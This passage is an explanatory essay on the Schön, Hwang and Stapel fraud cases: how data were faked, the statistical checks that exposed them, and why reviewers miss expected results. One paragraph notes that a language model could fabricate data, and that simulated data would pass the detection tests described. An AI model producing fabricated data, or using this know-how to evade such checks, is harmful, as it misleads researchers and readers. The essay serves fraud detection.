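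Monroe makes an exception for the molecular-layer results, which he says violated many known principles and met a lot of resistance inside and outside Bell Labs. He raised doubts about them with management in autumn 2001. Leo Kouwenhoven, a physicist at Delft, went further and told the university paper *Delta* that Schön's results "have never become widely accepted". His claim is hard to reconcile with the conference audience of 2000 and the many groups that tried to build on the work, but publication in *Nature* did not convince every physicist.

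Schön seems to have taken many of the details from his colleagues, such as how a curve should bend and which control measurement a paper needed. He could have found his main goals in any review of the field. When he moved to a device whose physics ruled out the result he wanted, he got the details wrong, and specialists objected.

### What stem-cell researchers were waiting for

In Hwang's method, nuclear transfer, substances in the egg can reset the nucleus of a body cell, so that genes silent in skin, for example, become active again. If the egg develops successfully, after five or six days it forms a blastocyst, a hollow ball of about a hundred cells. The researcher takes the inner cells and tries to keep them multiplying in a dish. If they keep dividing and can still form every type of tissue, they are an embryonic stem-cell line.

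The genes in the line are the patient's own, except for a small amount of DNA from the egg's mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. A doctor could hope to grow nerve cells for someone with a spinal injury, or insulin-producing cells for a diabetic.

Both halves of the procedure had already worked separately. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and other groups followed with mice and cattle. In 1998 a team in Wisconsin grew human embryonic stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. By 2001 researchers had combined the two steps in mice. A biologist in 2003 could reasonably expect someone to do the same with human cells soon.

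There were also reasons for doubt. In 2003 Schatten, who later became Hwang's co-author, and colleagues reported repeated failures in monkeys and suggested that existing techniques might not work in primates at all. Hwang's announcement the next year therefore answered a question on which specialists disagreed, and gave the answer most of them wanted.

His two papers also reported the kind of progress that the field needed. In 2004 the team said it had used 242 eggs to get one line. In 2005 it reported eleven lines from 185 eggs, or about one for every 17. Human eggs are scarce, and donating them requires hormone treatment and minor surgery. The reported improvement would have taken the method from a demonstration to something a hospital could consider using to make a line for a particular patient, with eggs from one or two donors.

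### One line with the wrong origin, and two presented as eleven

A team that claims to have made such a line must show that the cells are stem cells and that they came from the right person. The usual evidence for the second point is a DNA fingerprint, a measurement of the lengths of certain repeated stretches of DNA that vary a good deal between people. If two samples match at every place measured, they almost certainly come from the same person or from identical twins.

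In Hwang's 2004 paper, the egg and the body cell supposedly came from the same woman. An egg sometimes starts to develop without sperm or a transferred nucleus, which is called parthenogenesis. Stem cells from such an egg would also carry only her DNA, so a rough match with the donor could not rule out parthenogenesis. Hwang's team tested for it by looking at which genes were active, but conceded in the paper that they could not exclude it completely.

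Hwang's stem cell line probably came from an egg that started to develop by itself. According to Oransky's *All Hwang human cloning work fraudulent*, the Seoul National University committee concluded that the egg, which still had its own nucleus, had apparently fused with a polar body, a tiny cell that an egg sheds as it matures. The cells also did not match the named donor, so the published match was false wherever they came from. The photographs showed stem cells from MizMedi, a Seoul fertility hospital that worked with Hwang's team, according to Bioethics Today. If the committee was right about the origin, the team had a scientifically interesting line of real stem cells and reported it as the cloned line everyone was waiting for.

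According to McCook's account of the committee's interim report, only two of the eleven lines in the 2005 paper existed when the team submitted it. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four others in January. The team had not confirmed three more as stem-cell lines before submission, and there were no records for the remaining two. The four destroyed lines may never have been true stem-cell lines, because the team counted a line as established as soon as the first clump of cells appeared, and the committee found no record of the further tests needed to confirm it.

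All the data for the eleven stem cell lines came from two lines, which MizMedi had grown from embryos made by ordinary fertilisation. Hwang's team photographed cells from these two repeatedly and labelled the pictures as different patients' lines.

Stem cells from different people look much alike in photographs, but a DNA fingerprint of the MizMedi cells would not have matched the patient's. The team therefore left the stem cells out of the comparison. According to the Seoul committee, they divided a patient's ordinary body cells between two tubes and labelled one as the patient and the other as the stem-cell line. The testing laboratory analysed the samples correctly and found a perfect match.

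The tests on Snuppy, the cloned dog, show how an investigator can rule out this trick. Elaine Ostrander of the American National Human Genome Research Institute compared Snuppy with Tai, the hound that had supplied the nucleus. All 16 markers in the nuclear DNA matched, but the mitochondrial DNA differed in 12 places. A true clone should show both results, because its nucleus comes from the donor and its mitochondria come from another animal's egg. Ostrander told Oransky that if somebody had divided a tube of Tai's blood in two, the mitochondrial DNA would have been identical too.

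Hwang said in his defence that somebody had switched his cells for MizMedi's. The university committee answered that a switch could not explain the parthenogenetic line or excuse the invented fingerprints. In May 2006 Korean prosecutors partly supported his claim. They concluded that a junior researcher from the hospital had secretly put MizMedi cells into the team's dishes, and that Hwang at first believed the two resulting lines were real. They held him responsible for ordering the false data on the other lines. If they were right, a subordinate deceived Hwang for a time by giving him the result he hoped for, much as Stapel deceived his students.

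### What the reviewers of *Science* had in front of them

The paper reporting eleven cell lines reached *Science* in mid-March 2005, and the journal accepted it about two months later. Its reviewers had the evidence specialists normally ask for: DNA fingerprints that matched each line to a patient, photographs of the cells, and reports that the cells had passed the tumour test for true stem cells.

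The second paper also addressed the main scientific doubt about the first, which was that the 2004 cells might have come from parthenogenesis, in which an egg develops by itself. Some of the patients in the second paper were male, and such an egg cannot produce a man's DNA. This evidence should have settled the matter, provided that the tubes were correctly labeled. Hwang, like Schön, could learn from a reasonable objection to one claim what the next one had to include.

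*Science* later asked an outside committee led by the Stanford chemist John Brauman to examine how it had handled the papers. The committee reported in November 2006 that the editors had followed their procedures and put more effort into the papers than into most submissions. The review focused on whether the evidence, as presented, supported the conclusion, and it did. The reviewers did not have the cells, and journals did not usually ask for them. Few groups had yet cloned animals in this way, and Ostrander said after the scandal that the field had no agreed criteria for proving it. She expected the standard to eventually include sending samples to outside laboratories.

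Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, had defended the same division of labour after the Schön affair. He told *Physics Today* that referees have to assume good faith, because evaluating a paper becomes nearly impossible once they admit the possibility of fraud. He was probably right about how long it would take to check for fraud. But because they assumed good faith, the referees in both cases could ask only for more results of the kind the author was already inventing.

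### How the two compare with Stapel

Stapel needed to know only what one collaborator predicted. Schön learned what others expected from conversations and referees' reports, and Hwang's goal was publicly known. Stapel aimed for results one step beyond the published literature, while Schön's plastic superconductor and Hwang's eleven patient-matched cell lines, if real, would have put each man years ahead of his rivals.

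Yet both claimed advances toward goals their rivals had already chosen. Sarachik noted in 2009 that other researchers had by then achieved several of the things Schön had claimed, using different methods and materials. In 2013 a team in Oregon made human embryonic stem cells by nuclear transfer, nine years after Hwang said he had done it. Schön and Hwang were bold to claim their results so early, but the results were fairly conservative predictions of what their fields would achieve.

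Such results also attract people who want to use them. *Physics fraud compared to fraud and junk science* (2026), a blog post prompted by Reich's book, observes that Schön eventually had too much success, because people were interested enough to try his methods, which never worked. Dozens of laboratories needed his insulating film, whereas a finding about untidy rooms and stereotypes can stand for years if nobody needs it for the next experiment.

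He could in principle have benefited from the same attention. Reich points out that someone who fabricates a correct guess may get credit for the discovery if others confirm it with real data before anyone catches him. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, could think of only one reason to risk faking a spectacular result, which was that a "true believer" might hope someone else would prove him right.

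## The signs of fabrication in the data and who could have seen them

Stapel and Schön were careful with the features of their data that they expected people to check. They left signs of fabrication in the rest, and investigators found many of them with fairly simple arithmetic.

Statisticians for the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees compared the research materials, the data file and the published article, as far as each still existed. These often disagreed, but most discrepancies had a good explanation or came from carelessness, so a discrepancy alone was a weak warning sign. The committees concluded that the data were fabricated only in the remaining cases.

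### Copied respondents and complete files

The Noort Committee listed duplicated respondents among its grounds for 13 of the 21 Groningen publications in which it established fraud. Evidence from the data mattered more in Groningen than in Tilburg, because Stapel admitted fraud in only six of the 21 and was unsure about most of the others. The Levelt Committee could cite his admission for 27 of the 34 Tilburg publications.

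A data file normally has one row per respondent, in order of respondent number, so a copied row can be a hundred lines below the original. The statisticians re-sorted the rows, for example by score on the main outcome, which put identical rows next to each other.

Honest data can contain duplicate rows. Two questions with seven possible answers each allow only 49 different rows, so a file of 100 respondents must contain repeats. Ten such questions allow more than 280 million, but people's answers cluster, so repeats are more likely than they would be if every combination were equally common. For some experiments, the statisticians therefore simulated data with the same spread of answers and correlations between questions to work out how unlikely the observed number of duplicates was.

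Stapel also copied respondents from one experiment to another. In one Groningen dissertation, many respondents in a chapter 5 study were identical to respondents in chapter 4. For another article, the committee obtained two data sets that shared 95% of their rows. The set with suspicious duplicates gave the published results, and nobody could tell which set came from the actual data collection.

A file without any gaps is another warning sign. People who fill in a questionnaire by hand skip questions or write something illegible. If 100 people are each asked 20 questions and skip one question in 200 at random, the file should have about ten gaps, and the chance of it having none is less than 1 in 20,000.

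Whether a lack of missing answers suggests fabrication depends on how the data were collected and handled. An online form can refuse to accept a blank answer, and the committees found that some authors dropped missing answers from their analyses without mentioning it. Stapel's co-authors, however, had often prepared the paper questionnaires themselves, so they had reason to expect gaps in the file that came back.

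The committees also looked at how the scores were spread. In some suspicious files, everyone in the experimental group scored 6 or 7 and everyone in the control group scored 1 or 2. In real data, the groups' scores overlap, because people differ in ways that have nothing to do with the experiment.

### Averages that agree too well

Two experiments that measure the same thing should give slightly different averages, because different people take part. People who invent data tend to underestimate this chance variation and make repeated experiments too similar. In one of Stapel's articles, the averages for every repetition of a condition matched to four decimal places.

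Averages that match to four decimals are weaker evidence of fabrication than they seem. When 20 people answer a seven-point question, their average is a whole number divided by 20, so two groups of 20 with the same total have identical averages. If the groups have the same underlying average and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.3), about one pair in 20 will match. Three groups will all match about once in 370 times.

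The number of matches therefore matters more than the number of decimals. In *Emotion elicitor or emotion messenger?* (2008), which Stapel wrote with a colleague, 15 of the 32 cells in one table had an average and a standard deviation that also appeared elsewhere in the table, which is too many to reasonably attribute to chance.

The Levelt Committee sometimes claimed more than its published evidence supports. For *When different is better* (2007), another of Stapel's joint articles, it lists "conclusive evidence of copying data", but the only evidence it gives is that two questions had the same average, 3.53, among 70 people. If these were ordinary seven-point questions with similar underlying averages, the chance of a match was at least about 1 in 40. The committee may also have seen that the individual answers were identical, which would be far better evidence. It reports identical answers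 for 55 respondents in a different article.

Stapel's data also had too little chance variation where his theory predicted no effect. Psychologists often test for differences with an F-test, which compares the gaps between group averages with the scatter of scores within the groups. If the experiment had no effect, F is about 1 on average and varies by chance. In one article, all 24 F-tests that were supposed to find no difference between the experimental and control groups gave an F below 1.

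The committees call the chance of this "impossibly" small without printing the calculation. As an illustration, assume that there was really no effect, that the tests were independent and that the samples were large. With two groups, a single F falls below 1 with a probability of 0.683. The chance that all 24 do is

0.683²⁴ ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

With three groups, the probability for a single test is 0.632, and the chance for all 24 is about 1 in 60,000.

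These assumptions are rough. A small real effect would make values below 1 rarer, but tests on the same respondents are not fully independent, which could make a long run of low values more likely. The paper might also have listed only tests that found nothing significant. Even then, the chance of 24 in a row would be only about 1 in 2,800, since about 72% of non-significant two-group tests have an F below 1.

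The committees found the same pattern several times. This matters because a single result with a 1 in 10,000 chance could turn up by luck in a search through 137 publications. In a dissertation chapter that contained Stapel's data, the pattern occurred in 16 tests out of 16 in one study and 17 out of 17 in the next. On the same assumptions, with two groups, the chance of all 33 is about 1 in 300,000. Stapel seems to have made his results just as tidy when he predicted no effect as when he predicted one.

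The committees attributed the results of the 24 tests to selective manipulation, which could mean leaving out unwelcome results as well as inventing data. A run of low F values does not show which method produced it.

For the oldest papers, the statisticians had only the printed averages and test results. They used a statistical model to test whether those numbers were better explained by respondents' scores that were independent of each other, as they should be in an experiment, or by correlated scores, which are hard to avoid when one person makes them all up. Correlated scores were the better explanation in nine of the ten publications for which the committees reported "evidence of fraud" rather than established fraud.

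This method needs no data file, but it depends on the model's assumptions. The committees considered it fairly robust when those assumptions fail. It probably came from one of their members, the mathematical statistician C.A.J. Klaassen, whose preprint on detecting fabrication in this kind of result is on their reference list. Much of the case against Stapel's early work therefore relied on a new method that had not yet appeared in a journal.

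### Numbers that cannot be right

Some reported numbers are impossible whatever the data. If ten people answer a question in whole numbers, their average can be 4.3 or 4.4 but not 4.35. The Drenth and Noort Committees found averages that could not have come from the stated number of participants if the groups were about equal in size. In one paper, the average age of a group of undergraduates was 18, which the Drenth Committee also considered impossible. Few students are younger than that, so nearly everyone in the group would have had to be exactly 18.

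Readers can also check a standard deviation against the limits of the scale. On a seven-point scale with an average of 4, the standard deviation is about 3 at most, and it gets that high only if half the respondents choose 1 and the other half choose 7. From one published standard deviation, the committees worked out that every respondent must have chosen an end of the scale.

Other errors were in the statistical tests. One article reported a series of results such as t = 0.90 with p < .05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and for a t of 0.90 it is nearly 0.4. When the Levelt Committee said that a co-author should have recognised this as nonsense, the co-author was surprised.

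That surprise suggests ignorance more than guilt. Honest researchers also make rounding errors, copy numbers wrongly and misunderstand statistics. An impossible number is a good reason to ask for the data, but fairly weak evidence of fabrication.

### Effects that are too large

Explained variance is the share of the variation in an outcome that the experimental conditions account for. If conditions explain 20% of the variance in stereotyping scores, the other 80% comes from differences between people, measurement error and everything else the experimenter did not control.

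The Levelt Committee's statistician needed a baseline for judging Stapel's results, so in late 2011 master's students at Tilburg went through issues of two journals in which Stapel had often published. The explained variance averaged 22% and was below 35% in 80% of the cases. In several of Stapel's publications, it was 85% or 95%.

Men and women differ in height by about two standard deviations, so in a group with equal numbers of each, sex explains roughly half of the variance in height. For an experiment with two equal groups to explain 85% of the variance, the group averages must be almost five standard deviations apart. Stapel was reporting that a subtle cue, such as a briefly shown picture, could separate people's answers far more sharply than sex separates their heights.

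The benchmark probably made his effects look less unusual than they were, because journals prefer to publish clear effects and the true average is likely to be lower. Still, a large effect does not prove fraud, since some manipulations are strong and an outcome can be almost the same thing as the manipulation. The committees treated a very large effect as a reason to examine the data file more closely.

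They had a stricter test that did not depend on other people's studies. The reliability of an attitude questionnaire is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences instead of random error. Random error is unrelated to the experimental condition, so the condition cannot explain a larger share of the variance than the reliability. If the reliability is 0.36, the condition should explain no more than 36% of the variance.

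A result can also fail this test without exceeding the limit. Suppose an experiment explains 54% of the variance in a measure with a reliability of 0.60. Dividing 0.54 by 0.60 gives 0.90, so the experimental condition would have to explain 90% of the real differences between people. The committees regularly found corrected values this high in Stapel's work.

*The secret life of emotions* (2008) reported reliabilities between −0.2 and 0.36 for some measures. Researchers estimate reliability from how strongly the answers to related questions go together, so the estimate can fall below zero when the answers do not go together at all. The Levelt Committee considered these low values nearly impossible to reconcile with the size of the effects. In the second study, reliability rose to 0.87 for some of the same measures.

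These estimates can be too low, so a small excess over the limit is only weak evidence of fabrication. Large effects with reliabilities around zero are much harder to explain. A cue that really changed people's mood should have moved their answers to all the mood questions in the same direction, making those answers correlated.

For one article with this problem, *Information to go* (2010), the Levelt Committee thought it likely that somebody had chosen the averages first and then filled in answers to the separate questions to match, without making the answers correlate with each other. Such a file gives the predicted averages, and its fault appears only when someone checks the reliability. Some co-authors had deliberately left low reliabilities out of their articles. One said that supervisors urged them to sell the data as well as possible and not to alert editors and reviewers to problems.

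### Relationships invented one pair at a time

Many psychological theories involve a chain of causes. For example, a frightening film (X) makes people anxious (Z), and the anxiety makes them stereotype others more (Y). Researchers usually measure anxiety as well as stereotyping, to check that the film made people anxious.

If X affects Y only through Z, the three correlations must fit together:

r(XY) = r(XZ) × r(ZY)

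Suppose the film's correlation with anxiety is 0.4 and anxiety's correlation with stereotyping is 0.5. The correlation between the film and stereotyping should then be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Among people who are equally anxious, the film should make no difference to stereotyping.

Now suppose that somebody invents the data and gives most attention to the main result, a strong link between the film and stereotyping. He makes that correlation 0.8 and then adds plausible anxiety scores. All three correlations are in the predicted direction, so each looks fine alone. But the correlation between the film and stereotyping after removing the part that goes through anxiety, called the partial correlation, is

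(0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.76.

It should have been close to zero. The film has a very large effect on stereotyping, but anxiety, which was supposed to cause that effect, contributes almost nothing to it.

A partial correlation above zero can have an honest explanation. The film might also affect stereotyping in another way, such as by making people angry, or the questions might measure anxiety poorly. In this example, though, poor measurement could explain the whole gap only if the anxiety scale had a reliability of about 0.25 and anxiety predicted stereotyping perfectly.

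The committees were especially suspicious when a manipulation affected the final outcome more than it affected the state that was supposed to produce that outcome. They found this pattern in *Information to go*. A co-author following the usual routine would have checked that the manipulation affected the intermediate state, and then that it affected the outcome. Both checks would have succeeded, and the co-author would have seen the contradiction only by examining all three variables together.

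### The same tests on curves, photographs and DNA

Beasley and colleagues sorted the allegations against Schön into three classes: substituted data, unrealistic precision and results that contradict known physics. The first two have close parallels in Stapel's data.

Substituted curves in physics are like copied respondents in a survey. A real measurement has small random irregularities, or noise, that differ when the measurement is repeated. If each point on a curve is equally likely to lie just above or just below the smooth trend, two separate measurements will have the same sequence of highs and lows over 20 points about once in a million times. If the sizes of the deviations also match, coincidence is too unlikely to consider.

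An investigator can check whether one curve is a rescaled copy of another by dividing one by the other at each point. The ratio between two real measurements varies slightly from point to point, while a copy gives the same ratio throughout, such as the 3.96 in Schön's polythiophene figure.

Schön said he had mixed up figures. That could explain a whole duplicated figure, but not how part of a curve came to be joined to other data. Beasley and colleagues also thought he had made this supposed mistake so often that it suggested a deeper problem.

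Unrealistic precision means that the data lie closer to an ideal than chance allows, as with Stapel's repeated averages. Suppose a physicist tests 100 films until they break down and expects 25 to fail within a certain range of voltages. In an honest experiment, between 21 and 29 will fail in that range about seven times in ten. If every voltage range contains almost exactly the expected number, as in Schön's nearly perfect bell curve of failures, the data are suspect even if the expected numbers are correct.

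Contradicting known physics is a much less useful sign of fabrication, at least for a hoped-for result, because a real discovery can also show that the accepted explanation is wrong. The sign is stronger when the result also conflicts with the author's own description of the device. Beasley and colleagues put both kinds of conflict in the same class.

Hwang's photographs can be checked in the same way as Schön's curves. Cells in a dish do not settle into the same arrangement twice, so two pictures with matching cells in matching positions show the same cells. Anyone with the online supplement could compare the photographs.

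The DNA fingerprints were harder to judge because they were supposed to match. Each fingerprint is a trace with peaks. A person's DNA determines where the peaks are, while their heights and the background noise also depend on the sample and the run. Traces from a patient and a stem-cell line that really match should therefore have peaks in the same places but differ somewhat in peak height and noise. Traces that are nearly identical in every respect suggest that one sample was split between two tubes or that one trace was printed twice.

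Even this is a matter of degree, because two careful runs on similar samples can look much alike. Mitochondrial DNA is a clearer test, as it was for the cloned dog, unless the patient was the egg donor or related to her through the maternal line.

### Who could have seen each sign

Reviewers and other readers normally had only the article and its supplement. Some co-authors also had the data file. Only the investigators could collect files from many people, question witnesses and, in Hwang's case, test the cells.

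| Sign | Who could have seen it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Many identical averages and standard deviations | Readers | Copying error in the table |
| Impossible averages or p-values | Readers | Carelessness, poor statistics |
| Explained variance of 85% or more | Readers who knew what was normal | Very strong manipulation |
| Effect larger than the reliability allows | Readers if the article gave the reliability, otherwise co-authors with the file | Reliability estimated too low |
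| Long run of F values below 1 | Readers | Selective reporting |
| Same noise in two curves | Readers who compared the figures | Wrong file plotted |
| Same cells under two labels | Readers of the supplement | Mislabelled picture |
| No missing answers on paper questionnaires | Co-authors with the file | Somebody had already cleaned the file |
| Duplicated respondents within one study | Co-authors with the file | Few questions, short scales |
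| Three correlations that do not fit together | Mostly co-authors with the file | Another causal route, poor measurement |
| Respondents copied between different people's studies | Investigators | Files mixed up |
| Assistant's file differs from the student's file | Investigators | Documented corrections |
| DNA of the actual cells does not match the patient | Investigators | Samples mixed up |

Most of the signs that readers could see could also have come from carelessness or selective reporting. The signs that prove fabrication most directly tend to be ones that hardly anyone had access to. Fifteen matching cells in a single printed table are an exception, because they were public and very hard to explain any other way.

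Co-authors were in the best position to notice problems early. They could have re-sorted the rows or counted the gaps in a few minutes. But Stapel gave some of them only finished tables, so they saw no more of the data than a reviewer did, except for anything he left out of the article.

Colleagues could have found some signs of fabrication by asking the right people. One of Stapel's articles on the Iraq war included a study that he had supposedly carried out on a train, and its acknowledgements thanked students for their help. When the Levelt Committee asked the students, they said they had not helped collect those data. The committee also judged that some experiments would have been almost impossible to carry out in the circumstances described. Any reader could have questioned this, but someone who had organised research in schools would have noticed it sooner.

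Some people noticed warning signs at the time. A research master's student at Tilburg found suspicious patterns in the data. A few doctoral students at Groningen remarked among themselves that some results looked too good to be true, and two professors at Tilburg thought the same.

### The dispute over hindsight

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees harshly criticized those who had noticed nothing. They found it almost inconceivable that reviewers for leading journals had missed impossible p-values, experiments that could hardly have taken place and rows of identical averages. They made some allowance for doctoral students and postdocs, who worked under Stapel's direct influence, but none for other co-authors, fellow professors or reviewers. Cossins quotes their verdict of "a general neglect of fundamental scientific standards" in *Social Psychology Damned Again*.

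Many social psychologists took this as an attack on their whole field. Wolfgang Stroebe, an emeritus professor at Utrecht University, responded soon after the report appeared with *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*. He accused the committees of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was easy to foresee. The committees knew before they opened the files that most of the work was fraudulent, while the reviewers were reading manuscripts by a star with an unblemished reputation.

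He and two colleagues had studied 40 major fraud cases, few of them in psychology, and found that reviewers had caught hardly any. In one case, the medical researcher John Darsee had published a family tree in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which a 17-year-old father had children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Schön had published nearly identical graphs for different devices in two articles in *Science*. Nobody concluded from these cases that medicine or physics was a sloppy science.

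According to Stroebe, reviewers miss fraud because it is so rare that they do not consider it, because they see one paper at a time, and because fraudsters usually predict highly plausible effects.

Levelt and the chairs of the other two committees replied in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. They repeated that they were not judging social psychology as a whole. They conceded that a comparison with other fields would more than likely have shown that it was not unique, but said this was not part of their assignment. They added that many people had had a chance to notice something, since 70 co-authors and many reviewers had handled Stapel's 137 publications and eighteen doctoral committees had examined his students' work. His fraud had also become easier to detect over time, as the young whistleblowers showed.

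This is a better answer to the complaint about singling out one field than to the one about hindsight. Seventy co-authors and many reviewers missed the signs, which could mean that they were careless or that the signs were hard to see without prior suspicion. The whistleblowers are better evidence for the committees' view, since they had no official finding to guide them. But they worked in Stapel's department and watched him for months, which no reviewer could do.

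The committees had partly conceded the point in their own report, writing that many of the oddities in Stapel's methods and results had become explicit only in hindsight. For example, the Levelt Committee had students compile the benchmark for explained variance after the scandal broke, so it is unfair to expect a reviewer in 2008 to have had those figures. An experienced reviewer should still have found 95% strange.

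Reviewers needed much less hindsight to spot the plain errors. They didn't have to suspect fraud to see that t = 0.90 is not significant, or to ask why so many cells in a table were identical. Such a question would have helped an honest author and still required a dishonest one to give an answer. The committees seem right that reviewers should have caught these errors, but Stroebe also seems right that most reviewers would have taken them for mistakes. If so, closer reading might have led to many corrections but still taken some time to expose Stapel.

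If Stroebe is right that reviewers in medicine and physics missed equally obvious contradictions, social psychologists were not unusually careless, but peer review is a poor safeguard in all three fields. A fairer test of whether the signs were obvious only in hindsight would be to give reviewers a mix of sound and fabricated papers without telling them that any were fabricated. Neither side in this exchange offered evidence from such a test.

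### Data that would pass these tests

The committees pointed out that Stapel's "naive" way of inventing data almost guaranteed improbable results, but that statistically more advanced methods of fabrication do not. Most of their tests check for too little chance variation or for relationships that do not fit together, because people are bad at imitating chance and at keeping many variables consistent.

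Researchers routinely use computer programs to simulate data from a statistical model for honest purposes, such as planning how many participants a study needs. The simulated respondents are independent of each other, their averages vary by the right amount, and all the correlations follow from the same model. If somebody presented such a file as real, a test for naively invented data would not detect it, as long as the model was reasonable and the effect was of ordinary size.

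A clean result from these tests is therefore weak evidence that data are real, because it rules out only clumsy fabrication, and a competent fabricator could pass. The known cases may also give a misleading picture of how fabricators work, since investigators are more likely to catch those who leave obvious traces.

This matters for AI systems because they can produce data in more than one way. A language model that writes out a table of scores number by number works much as Stapel did at his keyboard, and it may leave similar traces, such as favourite numbers or too little variation. A model that writes and runs a simulation program gets its chance variation from a random number generator, so a method that reliably detects the first kind of data might not reliably detect the second. The committees' success in detecting one man's handmade data, reported in 2012, doesn't show how often either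 kind would be caught today.

Fabrication is harder to hide outside the data. A simulated file can have a perfect spread of answers, but there are still no completed questionnaires, no one at a school who remembers a visit, and no assistant who typed in the scores. The students whom Stapel thanked for the train study would have given the same answer however good his statistics were.

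## Why results that fit expectations are checked less

Apparently nobody asked the students about Stapel's train study before the Levelt Committee did, probably because its results gave readers no reason to. People tend to check a result when it surprises them. A referee who expected a difference and reads that there was none wonders whether the questionnaire was too vague or the sample too small. If the paper reports the expected difference, the same referee moves on to the discussion section. A fabricator who knows what result the referee expects can avoid much of the checking by reporting it.

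### Why people check surprising results first

Checking surprising results first is sensible as long as mistakes are honest. Suppose 1,000 studies each test a prediction, and nine in ten of the predictions are correct. In 100 of the studies, a serious flaw, such as a mislabelled column, makes the outcome random, so half of them agree with the prediction by luck. The other 900 studies are sound and always give the right answer.

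860 studies agree with the prediction (810 sound and 50 flawed) and 140 contradict it (90 sound and 50 flawed). About 36% of the studies that contradict the prediction are flawed, compared with about 6% of those that agree with it. An editor with time to check 140 studies should therefore check the ones that contradict it, and would find 50 of the 100 flawed studies. Checking 140 at random would find only about 14.

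Suppose there are also ten fabricated studies, whose authors all chose the predicted result. The editor who checks every surprising result still finds 50 honest flaws but none of the fabrications, while random checks would find one or two. Real fabricators don't always choose the predicted result, but the example shows how a good rule for finding errors can be useless for finding fraud.

### What a run of confirmations should tell an evaluator

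An evaluator can learn little about an author from a single expected result, but an author whose hypotheses always come out right is unusual. The evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to decide how much weight to give such a record. They multiply the probability of each explanation before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

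Suppose that 94% of authors are ordinary and confirm half of their hypotheses, 5% are brilliant and confirm 90%, and 1% are fabricators and confirm 95%. The true shares are unknown. Now suppose an author reports six separate experiments that all confirm the hypothesis.

| Kind of author | Probability before | Chance of six out of six | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% | 0.0147 | 30% |
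| Brilliant | 5% | 0.9⁶ = 53% | 0.0266 | 55% |
| Fabricator | 1% | 0.95⁶ = 74% | 0.0074 | 15% |

The run makes fabrication fifteen times as probable as before, but talent is still more than three times as probable as fabrication. An evaluator who looks only for the most likely explanation will therefore settle on talent.

A longer run of successes soon rules out an ordinary author, but it does little to distinguish a fabricator from a brilliant one. The fabricator's hypotheses succeed 95% of the time and the brilliant author's 90%, so each further success multiplies the odds of fabrication against brilliance by only about 1.06. Those odds start at 1 to 5, so it would take 30 successes in a row to make them even. If the fabricator lets one hypothesis in ten fail, their success rates are the same, so even a longer run can't distinguish them.

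The evaluator can separate them much faster with the data file. Suppose it contains a pattern of copied respondents that is 50 times as likely if the author is a fabricator. The probability of fabrication rises from 15% to about 90%. A 15% chance is far too low to accuse anybody, but high enough to justify asking for the file.

A referee who sees only one paper usually can't make this calculation. A single confirmed hypothesis raises the probability of fabrication from 1% to 1.8%. Stapel's close colleagues could see his whole run of results, but they also had the most reason to think him brilliant.

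### How reviewers treat results they agree with

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested whether reviewers judge the same study differently when they like its result. He sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work. Critics argued that children lose interest in a task once the rewards stop, which most behaviourists strongly denied.

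The manuscript described an invented experiment in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. In one version, the rewarded children did better than the others after the rewards ended, as behaviourists would predict. In another, Mahoney kept the same figures but swapped the labels of two groups, so that the rewarded children did worse.

He received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the result supported behaviourism and 2.4 when it didn't, although the methods section was identical. Their recommendations on publication averaged 3.2 and 1.8 respectively. One reviewer of the version that supported behaviourism called it "a very fine study", while a reviewer of the other version found "so many problems with this paper".

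The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the methods section, the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed twelve children. Of the reviewers who read the welcome result, 25% mentioned the mistake, compared with 71% of those who read the unwelcome one.

The percentages are 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. If one more reviewer in the first group had mentioned the mistake, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Some reviewers may also have noticed the mistake and kept quiet because they liked the paper. That would help a fabricator just as much, since the reviewers would not be asking about the discrepancy.

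Another group read the manuscript without any results. They gave it about the same recommendation score (3.4) as those who saw the welcome result, and 36% mentioned the mistake, although they had no table to make it more obvious. This suggests that reviewers check little by default and check more when they dislike a result. The methods scores are less clear, because this group's average of 3.4 was about halfway between those of the other two groups.

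Edwards (1996) writes that psychologists commonly propose the same mechanism, in which people take arguments that agree with their beliefs at face value and scrutinize those that don't. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, looked for it in scientists. In his first study, advanced science students rated research reports higher in quality when they agreed with the conclusions, and the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

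For his second study, Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics a made-up report of a telepathy experiment, as ersby (2013) recounts in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. He varied the result and the quality of the methods, such as how well the experimenters had separated the sender from the receiver. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments that supported their views. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but that difference was only marginally significant.

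A sceptic who thinks telepathy is almost certainly impossible should suspect a flaw in any experiment that seems to prove it, just as the editor in the earlier example should suspect surprising results. The parapsychologists could reason the same way from the opposite belief. But the written comments suggest that neither belief made people good at judging methods. Most comments were negative, and the well-designed experiments did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the poor ones.

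Later studies found the same tendency. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading the report. Those whose predictions came true rated the methods more highly. In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported that prior beliefs affected the judgements of psychologists (graduate students and faculty) more than those of undergraduates. Yet only the psychologists could recognize weak results from an experiment.

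### Positive results and planted errors

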